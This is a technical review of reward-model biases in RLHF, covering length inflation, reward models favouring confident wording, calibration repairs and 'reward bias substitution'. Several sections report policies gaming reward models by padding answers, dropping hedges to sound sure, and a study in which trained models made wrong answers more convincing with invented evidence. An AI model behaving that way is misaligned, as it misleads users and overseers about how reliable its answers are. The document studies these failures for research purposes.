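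They then kept PPO the same and changed the reward model's training data in three ways. The first balanced the data by discarding pairs until winners that were, say, 20 tokens longer than the loser were as common as winners that were 20 tokens shorter. The second added pairs in which an answer that had lost its original comparison was labeled better than an answer to a different question. This teaches relevance and doesn't target length directly. The third kept only the pairs about which an earlier reward model had been unsure, roughly half of the data. Each cell in the table gives the reward model's accuracy, then the correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

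| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Unsure pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but also lowered accuracy to close to the 50% expected from guessing. Balancing also shrinks the dataset, which may explain part of the drop. Adding mismatched answers was the only change that weakened the correlation without reducing accuracy.

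The most informative policy came from the balanced Stack data. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and the simulated raters preferred them to standard PPO's 257-token answers 57% of the time. Only the reward model had changed, not the optimiser or the starting model, which is good evidence that the reward model drove the lengthening on Stack.

PPO does not lengthen answers with every reward model. The scores of one reward model, trained to detect harmlessness, had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because a short refusal is often harmless, and PPO against it did not make answers longer.

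The other results were less clear-cut. On RLCD, the policy trained with mismatched answers wrote 112 tokens, compared with 94 under standard PPO, even though its reward model's scores were less correlated with length. A reward model's correlation with length on ordinary answers is evidently a poor predictor of how long a policy's answers will be after optimisation.

### What the raters contribute and what the reward model adds

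Human labels in these datasets mildly favour longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would match the label for 55.7% of WebGPT pairs and 59.6% of Stack pairs. The figure is highest, at 63.1%, for RLCD pairs, which were not labelled by people.

But even a slight preference for longer answers can do damage. In Bradley–Terry terms, a reward model that learned only the WebGPT raters' preference for length, and was perfectly calibrated to it, would score the longer of two answers log(0.557/0.443) ≈ 0.23 points higher. With the KL penalty that Singhal and colleagues used (β = 0.04), this gap would multiply the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.23/0.04), or about 300, at the penalised optimum. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but it still pushes towards longer answers, even when the reward model correctly predicts what raters prefer.

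The correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT mostly reflects how little the reward model learned about qualities other than length. It doesn't show that the model exaggerates people's preference for longer answers, because correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes along with length, not how many points each extra token adds. A model that had learned only about length could have a correlation near 1 and still predict people's choices correctly.

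Singhal and colleagues found signs of this failure when they tracked each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed close to zero. When the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most cases where the reward model confidently favored the wrong answer. Length was easy to learn, and the models apparently learned little else with confidence. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

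Other work suggests that reward models can learn to favour length even when their training data doesn't. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on data in which the preferred answers were shorter on average (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Its scores on a separate benchmark still correlated with length at 0.53. This is only suggestive, because the longer answer may still have been preferred in most of the training pairs, and the benchmark's longer answers may have been better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models with the majority of three new human judgements per example, and found that the models were badly miscalibrated on length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. If the models had only learned their raters' preferences, they should have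 matched the human judgements more closely.

### Are longer answers simply better?

People may prefer longer answers because they are more informative, in which case a reward model that favours them is working as intended. Some of the sample answers from Singhal and colleagues fit this explanation. When asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The policy trained with PPO correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and explained why the other options were wrong.

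Other samples are padded. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy gave a long paragraph that covered discomfort, safety and medical conditions and ended with the claim that it was mostly a matter of choice. Extra sentences also add claims, some of which may be false.

Length carries some information about preferences, so a reward model that ignores it will sometimes give a higher score to an answer that is too short. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of two common remedies for length bias, balancing the data and giving length a separate output. Both lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

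But the objection can't explain why the balanced Stack policy's answers won more often than standard PPO's, even though they were 42% shorter and the raters probably favored longer answers. Nor can it explain why the longest of eight answers did no better than an ordinary one on WebGPT and RLCD. Some additional length probably helps when an answer is too thin, but reward models seem to keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

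### A separate output for length

An ensemble doesn't fix length bias, because its members tend to share it. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to make a single reward model learn length and quality separately. Their model has two output layers, or "heads", instead of one, and both take the same internal representation of an answer as input. One head produces a quality score *Q* and the other a length score *S*. Developers discard the length head before training the policy.

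Three losses push the heads apart. The first is the usual ranking loss, applied to the sum of the two scores, with *w* for the winner and *l* for the loser:

$$-\log\sigma\big[(Q_w+S_w)-(Q_l+S_l)\big]$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If the winner is much longer than the loser, a high length score can account for the win, so the quality head has less to explain. On its own, this loss doesn't determine which head should do what. The second loss assigns the roles, using the correlation ρ between scores and token counts in each training batch:

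$$\left|\rho(Q,\text{length})\right|-\rho(S,\text{length})$$

The second loss is lowest, at −1, when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect correlation with it. The third loss is the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weights, which is zero when the heads use perpendicular directions in the representation. Setting all the quality head's weights to zero would also make this loss zero, so the method fixes the size of the weights.

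Chen and colleagues trained such a model on about 22,000 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant project, starting from the 7-billion-parameter chatbot Vicuna. The rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy on the test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though the longer answer had won in 66% of them.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Quality head alone |
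|---|---|---|
| Longer answer won | 86.8% correct | 82.4% correct |
| Shorter answer won | 39.3% correct | 45.4% correct |

The second row shows that when people had preferred the shorter answer, the repaired model still picked the longer one more than half the time. One possible reason is that longer answers in these data also had other attractive features. Another is that the loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, but only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the policy. Quality scores can be unrelated to length across the batch and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

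The policies still improved. GPT-4, the judge, tends to rate longer answers higher, so Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal average length. Above 210 tokens, policies trained on the quality head did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, under both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. Eight college students then compared answers from policies of similar length and also preferred those trained on the quality head. The study was small, with 60 prompts in each comparison, but matching the lengths removes the most obvious source of bias.

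The students compared their results with those of policies trained under a length penalty, a simpler remedy that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. The penalty helped, but less than the second head did. A fixed penalty per token can remove only a linear relationship between length and score, and that relationship may shift as the policy changes. A length penalty can also have unwanted side effects, such as making a model overconfident.

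### The same bias without a reward model

Answers also grow longer under DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. When Singhal and colleagues applied DPO to their datasets, average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied the effect in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Preferred answers in their data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as either kind. On the dialogue data, they became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Lower values of β, which let the model move further from the SFT model, gave longer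 answers.

Park and colleagues checked how DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), related to length. They found little or no correlation on the answers in the training data, but on answers that the trained policy wrote itself, length explained 30–46% of the variation in the implicit reward. A developer who looked for length bias only in the training comparisons would have missed this correlation. Part of it may come from the formula itself, which adds up log(π/π₀) over the tokens of an answer. On the policy's own text, each token contributes a positive amount on average, so longer answers tend to get a higher implicit reward.

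Their remedy starts from the penalised objective and subtracts a charge of α per token from the reward. Carrying the charge through the DPO derivation adds one term to the loss, which becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right]$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in an answer. If the winner is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of its win, and the policy learns less from the pair. With α = 0.01, at the start of training, a winner 100 tokens longer than the loser gets a weight of 0.27 in the update instead of the usual 0.5. A winner 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73.

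With this term, a policy could move much further from its starting point without its answers getting longer. Park and colleagues compared such policies with ordinary DPO policies whose answers had the same average length. With GPT-4 as the judge, the regularised policies' win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

### Newer reward models and the opposite error

Developers have since curated preference data to remove the bias towards longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models. Four were recent and near the top of a public leaderboard, while the fifth, built on the language model DeBERTa, dates from 2023.

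They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because a solution can grow longer without becoming less correct. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempted each problem up to 100 times, producing a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution into a verbose version two to three times as long, averaging 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should rank the original and verbose versions above the wrong solution equally often. The table shows how often each reward model ranked them above it. The last column gives the results for the verbose version after a correction to the reward model.

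| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, and did well only when the correct solution was also the longer one. All four newer models have the opposite bias and are more likely to prefer a wrong solution when the correct one is padded. The AllenAI model is 81% accurate on concise solutions but close to chance on verbose ones. If the rewriting introduced mistakes into some solutions, those mistakes would account for part of the drop in accuracy, but not for the differences between reward models, since all of them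 scored the same text.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model by editing its internal representations. They average the representations of verbose solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to a unit vector **p**. They then replace each representation **h** with **h** − (**p**·**h**)**p**, which removes its component along **p**. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. For the DeBERTa model, the correction removed the apparent skill on verbose solutions and left accuracy near chance.

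On that general benchmark, the newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers there may often be better, whereas the padding in the maths solutions adds nothing that matters. Training depends on comparing answers to the same prompt, and among those the absolute correlation averaged only 0.10 across the five models.

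A policy trained on one of these models still learned to write much longer answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, used GRPO to train the language model Qwen3-8B against Skywork-Llama-8B. On Arena-Hard, a set of demanding chat prompts, average length doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. They then repeated the training with the reward divided by 1 + 0.33 × (answer's length / group's average length). The answers averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8, so the policy hadn't needed the extra length to improve.

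A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, fared worse under the unmodified reward. On another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, its average answer grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Li, Lou and colleagues blame the reward model's bias towards long answers. With the rescaled reward, the model's answers averaged 859 tokens and its score was 44.1.

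## Reward models that prefer answers that sound sure

Some reward models favour answers that sound sure. Tone is harder to measure than length, so Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had models end each answer with a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They then studied how the ratings affected reward models' scores and how training changed the ratings.

### The same answer with two ratings

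The audit used RewardBench, a public test set that gives each prompt a better answer ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). Leng and colleagues added an instruction asking for a confidence rating and attached a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each answer. The ratings were random whole numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence rating, the reward models preferred the copy with the high rating. They did this for rejected answers as well as chosen ones, though the preference is defensible only for chosen ones, since a good answer deserves some confidence. When the chosen answer had a low rating and the rejected answer a high one, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than they did without ratings.

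Every reward model in the audit had this bias, though its strength varied. One of them was a DPO-trained language model, with its implicit reward as the score. Leaving out the instruction weakened the bias but did not remove it. (A rejected answer isn't always a false one. It may have lost because it was dull, so the audit concerns quality in general more than truth.)

Preference datasets rarely contain numerical ratings, so the reward models probably didn't learn this from votes on ratings. They may have carried it over from ordinary wording. Fein and colleagues tested the effect of wording on the five reward models from their length audit by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five preferred a wrong answer without this hedge to the same answer with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

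Their correction, which removes one direction from the reward model's internal representation, reduced the penalty on hedging in all five models and left average benchmark accuracy at 70.1%. Afterwards, the reward models preferred the unhedged version on questions they ranked correctly and the hedged version on questions they ranked incorrectly. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with these reward models, so their results can't show how much of the bias it would learn.

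### Expected calibration error

To measure the effect on a policy, researchers compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\right|$$

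Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3 | 40 | 20 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 24 points. A model that claimed 100% every time with the same six correct answers would have an ECE of 40.

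A low ECE doesn't make the ratings useful. If the model said 60% every time, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from the ratings which answers to check. Leng and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly picked wrong one, counting a tie as half. Random ratings would give an AUC of 50%, and the model in the table has an AUC of 52%.

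### Before and after RLHF

Leng and colleagues first compared two public models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, to their versions from before RLHF. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the earlier versions gave a fairly wide range of confidence ratings, while the later versions gave mostly high ones. The pattern was the same on five other datasets.

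More confidence does not always mean worse calibration, because training can raise accuracy too. The paper's results for ordinary PPO are mixed, although its text says that PPO made calibration worse. When Llama3-8B answered without showing its working, PPO lowered ECE on four of six datasets. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, PPO raised average confidence on all six datasets, usually by about a point, but accuracy rose by more on four of them.

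### Two repairs

The first repair retrains the reward model. Leng and colleagues took about 2,500 answer pairs from each of a dozen preference datasets, keeping pairs with a clear gap in quality where the data recorded one. They made two copies of every answer, one with a high rating and one with a low rating, and fine-tuned an existing reward model to lower

$$-\log\sigma\big[r(y_w,\text{high})-r(y_w,\text{low})\big]-\log\sigma\big[r(y_l,\text{low})-r(y_l,\text{high})\big]$$

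where *y_w* is the chosen answer and *y_l* the rejected one. The first term rewards a preference for high confidence on the chosen answer, and the second a preference for low confidence on the rejected one. A reward model that ignores the ratings has a loss of 1.39. One that adds two points for high confidence everywhere has a loss of 2.25, because what it gains on chosen answers is much less than what it loses on rejected ones. Both sides of each comparison contain the same answer, so length and content cancel out.

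After this retraining, the reward model scored rejected answers higher when they came with low ratings, and it ranked unmodified answers about as well as before. PPO then ran as usual with the new reward model.

The second repair keeps the old reward model and changes how PPO uses its score. When an answer includes a rating, the method strips the rating off and scores the bare answer, which gives *r̂*. It compares this score with Δ, a running average of recent scores. After each batch, the new Δ is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's average. The policy's reward is then

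$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\Delta)\,(s-0.5)$$

where *s* is the stated confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *w* is 2. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer scoring 2 earns 3 with full confidence and 1 with none. An answer scoring 0 earns −1 with full confidence and 1 with none. Full confidence therefore doubles an answer's distance from the average, while zero confidence always earns exactly the average.

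Neither repair requires labels showing which answers are true, which makes them easier to apply but also limits them. "Good" means good according to the preference data or the old reward model, so a falsehood that people like would still earn a bonus for confidence. The second formula is also linear in *s*, so a policy that maximised it perfectly would give only ratings of 10 and 0, even for an answer with a 70% chance of being above average.

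### Results by dataset

PPO used 20,480 prompts, and a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for a rating. A control run used these prompts with the old reward model. The table gives Llama3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE), in points, when it answered directly.

| Dataset | SFT | Ordinary PPO | Control: confidence prompts, old reward model | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
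|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

Both repairs beat ordinary PPO on every dataset, but they work mainly by lowering the model's confidence overall. They barely improve how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With the retrained reward model, the AUC for this ranged from 49% to 61%. On GSM8K without showing its working, the model was right only 12% of the time, but its average stated confidence was still around 96%.

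Results on GSM8K look better when the model can write out its reasoning. Leng and colleagues report that, in this setting, the retrained reward model cut ECE by 6.44 points. It also raised accuracy by 2.73 points over the control run's 74.3%, and by 3.1 points over ordinary PPO.

The repairs did little harm to general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, ordinary PPO scored 8.00, PPO with the retrained reward model 8.05 and PPO with the adjusted reward 7.87. Raising *w* from 0.5 to 2 cut the ECE on CommonsenseQA from 15.5 to 4.6 points but lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

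Using both repairs together worked no better than using one, and the retraining seems easy to disrupt. When Leng and colleagues added the usual ranking loss to the retraining, ECE returned to roughly the control run's level on most datasets.

### Why the control run matters most

The control run and the run with the retrained reward model differed only in the reward model, with the same starting model, prompts and optimiser settings. Using the retrained reward model lowered ECE on all six datasets for both Llama3-8B and a second language model, Mistral-7B, by an average of about 8 points for each. PPO and the confidence prompts therefore did not cause the overconfidence by themselves.

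In ordinary PPO, the prompts never asked for a confidence rating, so the old reward model's bias towards high ratings had little opportunity to affect the policy. The control run used the same reward model but included some prompts that did ask for ratings, and Llama3-8B's average stated confidence across the six datasets rose from about 95% to 99.7%. On GSM8K without working, it gave practically every answer the maximum rating and was right 10% of the time. Its AUC there was exactly 50%, as it must be when every rating is the same.

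Mistral-7B moved in the same direction but less far. Its runs used five times the KL penalty and a fifth of the learning rate, and one would expect this weaker optimisation to produce a weaker effect.

Extra training data could account for part of the improvement, because the retrained reward model saw answers that the old one may not have seen. Leng and colleagues separated the effect of the extra data from that of the confidence terms in a DPO version of the experiment. Additional training on the same pairs without ratings cut Mistral-7B's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 17.7 to 11.6 points, and adding the confidence terms cut it to 5.1. On SciQ, the extra data alone did better (1.5 points, against 9.7 with the confidence terms). The PPO experiment has no equivalent control, but its retraining loss only compares an answer with itself, with different ratings, so it is hard to see how the extra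 data could have helped except through the ratings.

These runs also show that a model can become more certain without making more errors. On CommonsenseQA, average stated confidence was about 94% under ordinary PPO and almost 100% in the control run, while accuracy rose slightly, from 76.4% to 77.5%. A reward model that favours confidence removes the expressions of doubt that would have helped readers decide which statements to check, even when it adds no false statements.

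### What raters do with doubt

Reward models may have learned this preference from human raters. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty ("I'm sure it's") and doubt ("maybe it's"). Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In pairwise comparisons, raters chose text that expressed doubt 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text that expressed certainty. The raters therefore seem to have penalised doubt more than they rewarded certainty.

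This doesn't prove the raters were biased, because hedged answers may be worse. Zhou and colleagues also put multiple-choice questions to nine chatbots from the GPT, Claude and Llama 2 families. Answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, and answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. A rater who marked down hedged answers from these models would therefore often have been correct. A cleaner test would show raters the same answer with and without the hedge, as the audits did with reward models.

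The reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedging much more strongly than the raters had. Fein and colleagues later audited the same DeBERTa model. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain openings such as "The answer is" an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that people would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, whereas the raters had shown only a mild preference. However, the openings had no answer after them, so they were unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

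Zhou and colleagues then compared three related GPT-3 models. The base and supervised models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF model expressed certainty more often. These are finished commercial models that also differ in other ways, so the result is consistent with the reward model explanation but doesn't show that the reward model caused the difference.

Readers take an unhedged answer as a confident one. In a trivia game, participants decided whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and looked up about 90% of hedged answers. A reward model can therefore make a language model sound sure of everything just by discouraging hedging.

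Another version of the game had 50 rounds with feedback after each one, and five of the first 20 answers were wrong but confidently worded. Participants made good decisions in 76% of those rounds. This rose to only 86% in the next 30 rounds, when the wording was reliable again. People who had instead seen five needlessly hesitant answers recovered to 98%. Each group had 25 people, but the results suggest that overconfidence does more lasting damage to trust than excessive doubt.

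### Persuading people of wrong answers

A policy can also learn to make wrong answers more convincing, which is worse than wrong answers merely getting a high rating. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from models before and after PPO. In one task, the models answered questions about a long story and argued for their answers, and the judges had three minutes for each. In the other, the models wrote programs, and the judges had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer, counting only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

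| Task | Source of the reward | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. After PPO, the policies' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, their invented evidence was more believable, and their faulty programs were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

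But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a serious problem with the story experiments: neither reward model was given the story. The policy received only a shortened version, which in 86–88% of cases left out the information needed to answer. One of the original researchers replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full story either, though those judges had other help.

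Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with a newer language model, gave both models the full story and made some smaller fixes. PPO then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only the setting with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study.

The human judgements still show that people found the trained models' wrong answers more convincing, but the story experiments no longer support the claim that standard RLHF produces this effect. They better support the narrower claim that a reward model unable to check an answer can only reward how plausible it sounds, and a policy unable to find the answer can only improve at sounding plausible. The programming result is less affected, although about a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short. The reward there came from a fixed rule that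 missed most bugs but did not favour confident wording.

### Newer models, and overconfidence from other causes

Leng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Most of that evidence concerns the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, which may differ from the confidence it states in words.

GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical exam questions an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. This compares two different models rather than one model before and after RLHF, so it neither supports nor refutes the case against reward models.

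*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and its SFT version were better calibrated, while the version that had also gone through DPO was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that the first two were trained on a "proper" loss, which is lowest when predicted probabilities match the real ones. Maximising a reward doesn't have this property. On this account, even an unbiased reward model would leave a policy overconfident, much as the penalised optimum turns a moderate preference into near-certainty.

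Work on newer models has found overconfidence where no reward model favours it. A length penalty can produce it, and so can scoring rules that reward guessing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma models with several rewards. Rewarding only correct answers left them the most overconfident. A reward based on the Brier score, which charges the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), gave good calibration. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected charge for stating *s* is

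$$p\,(1-s)^2+(1-p)\,s^2$$

This is lowest at *s* = *p*, so the best rating for an answer with a 70% chance of being right is 70%.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* also found overconfidence after training on checkable answers. Such a model reaches its decision while reasoning and then only copies it out, so the probability of the written decision carries no information about confidence. Adjusting those probabilities directly during training cut expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 9 points without reducing accuracy.

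A better reward may not be enough if the model gives nearly the same confidence rating every time, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce ratings that the model sometimes tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem in open-weight reasoning models. It proposes supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with target ratings derived from the model's own sampled answers, so that the model starts out using a wide range of ratings. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks and with several reinforcement learning methods.

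## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with and without a length penalty, a fixed deduction from the reward for each token, meant to offset length bias. The penalty shortened the model's answers, but it also made the model slightly more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. They call this "reward bias substitution", meaning that a fix for one bias shifts the policy along some other feature.

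### The training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Lamparth and colleagues trained it with GRPO for 600 updates on chat prompts from a public collection called UltraFeedback. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They changed its score to

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

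where *n*(*y*) is the number of tokens in the answer. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and did four runs with different random seeds for each value.

These penalties are large. At λ = 8, an answer loses 8 points for every extra 100 tokens. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer 100 tokens longer than another matches its total reward only if the reward model's scores imply that people would prefer the longer one by nearly 3,000 to 1. At λ = 4, the ratio is 55 to 1.

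To measure confidence, the researchers asked each model 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. Each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked the guesses against the reference answers. The researchers also used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects. The last column of the table includes 95% confidence intervals.

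| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% (82–85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% (29–52) |
| Expected calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 (32–50) |
| AUC of confidence | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% (62–69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% (60–63) |

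Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The runs differed only in λ and the random seed, so the penalty caused the shift at λ = 8.

Most of the increase in overconfidence came from lost accuracy. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, as confidence rose by 4 points and accuracy fell by 15.

The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, because the interval extends about twelve points either side of 41%. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give about three points either side. The four runs must therefore have ended far apart, and some probably lost much less accuracy than the average.

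Some of the lost accuracy could also come from the model declining to answer, which earns no credit. The researchers didn't count refusals, but they consider a rise unlikely, partly because rescaling the confidence ratings can't change accuracy. That is true, but it doesn't show how often the model declined.

### Did RLHF raise confidence by itself?

Earlier work often attributed overconfidence to RLHF in general. The λ = 0 runs used ordinary RLHF and did not change stated confidence. This fits the small rise that Leng and colleagues found under ordinary PPO.

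But these runs don't rule out RLHF as a cause of overconfidence. The starting model already claimed 81% confidence while getting 56% of its answers right, so any overconfidence from Meta's own training was already present. The new training was also brief. Lamparth and colleagues make this point when discussing a 2024 comparison by Hosking and colleagues, which involved much longer training and found that models trained with RLHF gave more assertive answers. Assertive wording also differs from a stated probability.

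They also contrast their result with a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic that RLHF had distorted the probabilities a model assigned to multiple-choice answers, but that a single rescaling largely repaired them. Rescaling can't repair the λ = 8 models, because their AUC fell, and rescaling the ratings without changing their order doesn't change the AUC.

### How a charge on length can raise confidence

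A policy penalized for each token can reduce the penalty by dropping hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and Fein and colleagues found that reward models already give lower scores to answers with that phrase. If long answers tend to be hedged, a reward for length also encourages hedging, and removing that reward leaves nothing to offset the reward model's bias toward confidence.

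A small example shows how this works. Describe each answer by its length, confidence and truthfulness, measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Suppose these are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ, and the judge's score is a weighted sum of them with weights **c**. The penalised optimum multiplies the starting distribution by e^(**c**·**y**/β). Completing the square shows that the result is another normal distribution with the same covariance and with mean

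$$\frac{\Sigma\,\mathbf{c}}{\beta}$$

Changing the weight on one feature therefore also changes the average of every feature correlated with it. If the weight on length changes by Δ*c*, average confidence changes by Cov(length, confidence) × Δ*c*/β.

In this example, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with truthfulness, and confidence and truthfulness are uncorrelated. β is 1, and the weights on confidence and truthfulness are 0.5 and 1. The table shows the trained policy's averages for different weights on length.

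| Weight on length | Length | Confidence | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (biased towards long answers) | 1.05 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 0 (bias removed) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| −1 (biased against long answers) | −0.95 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

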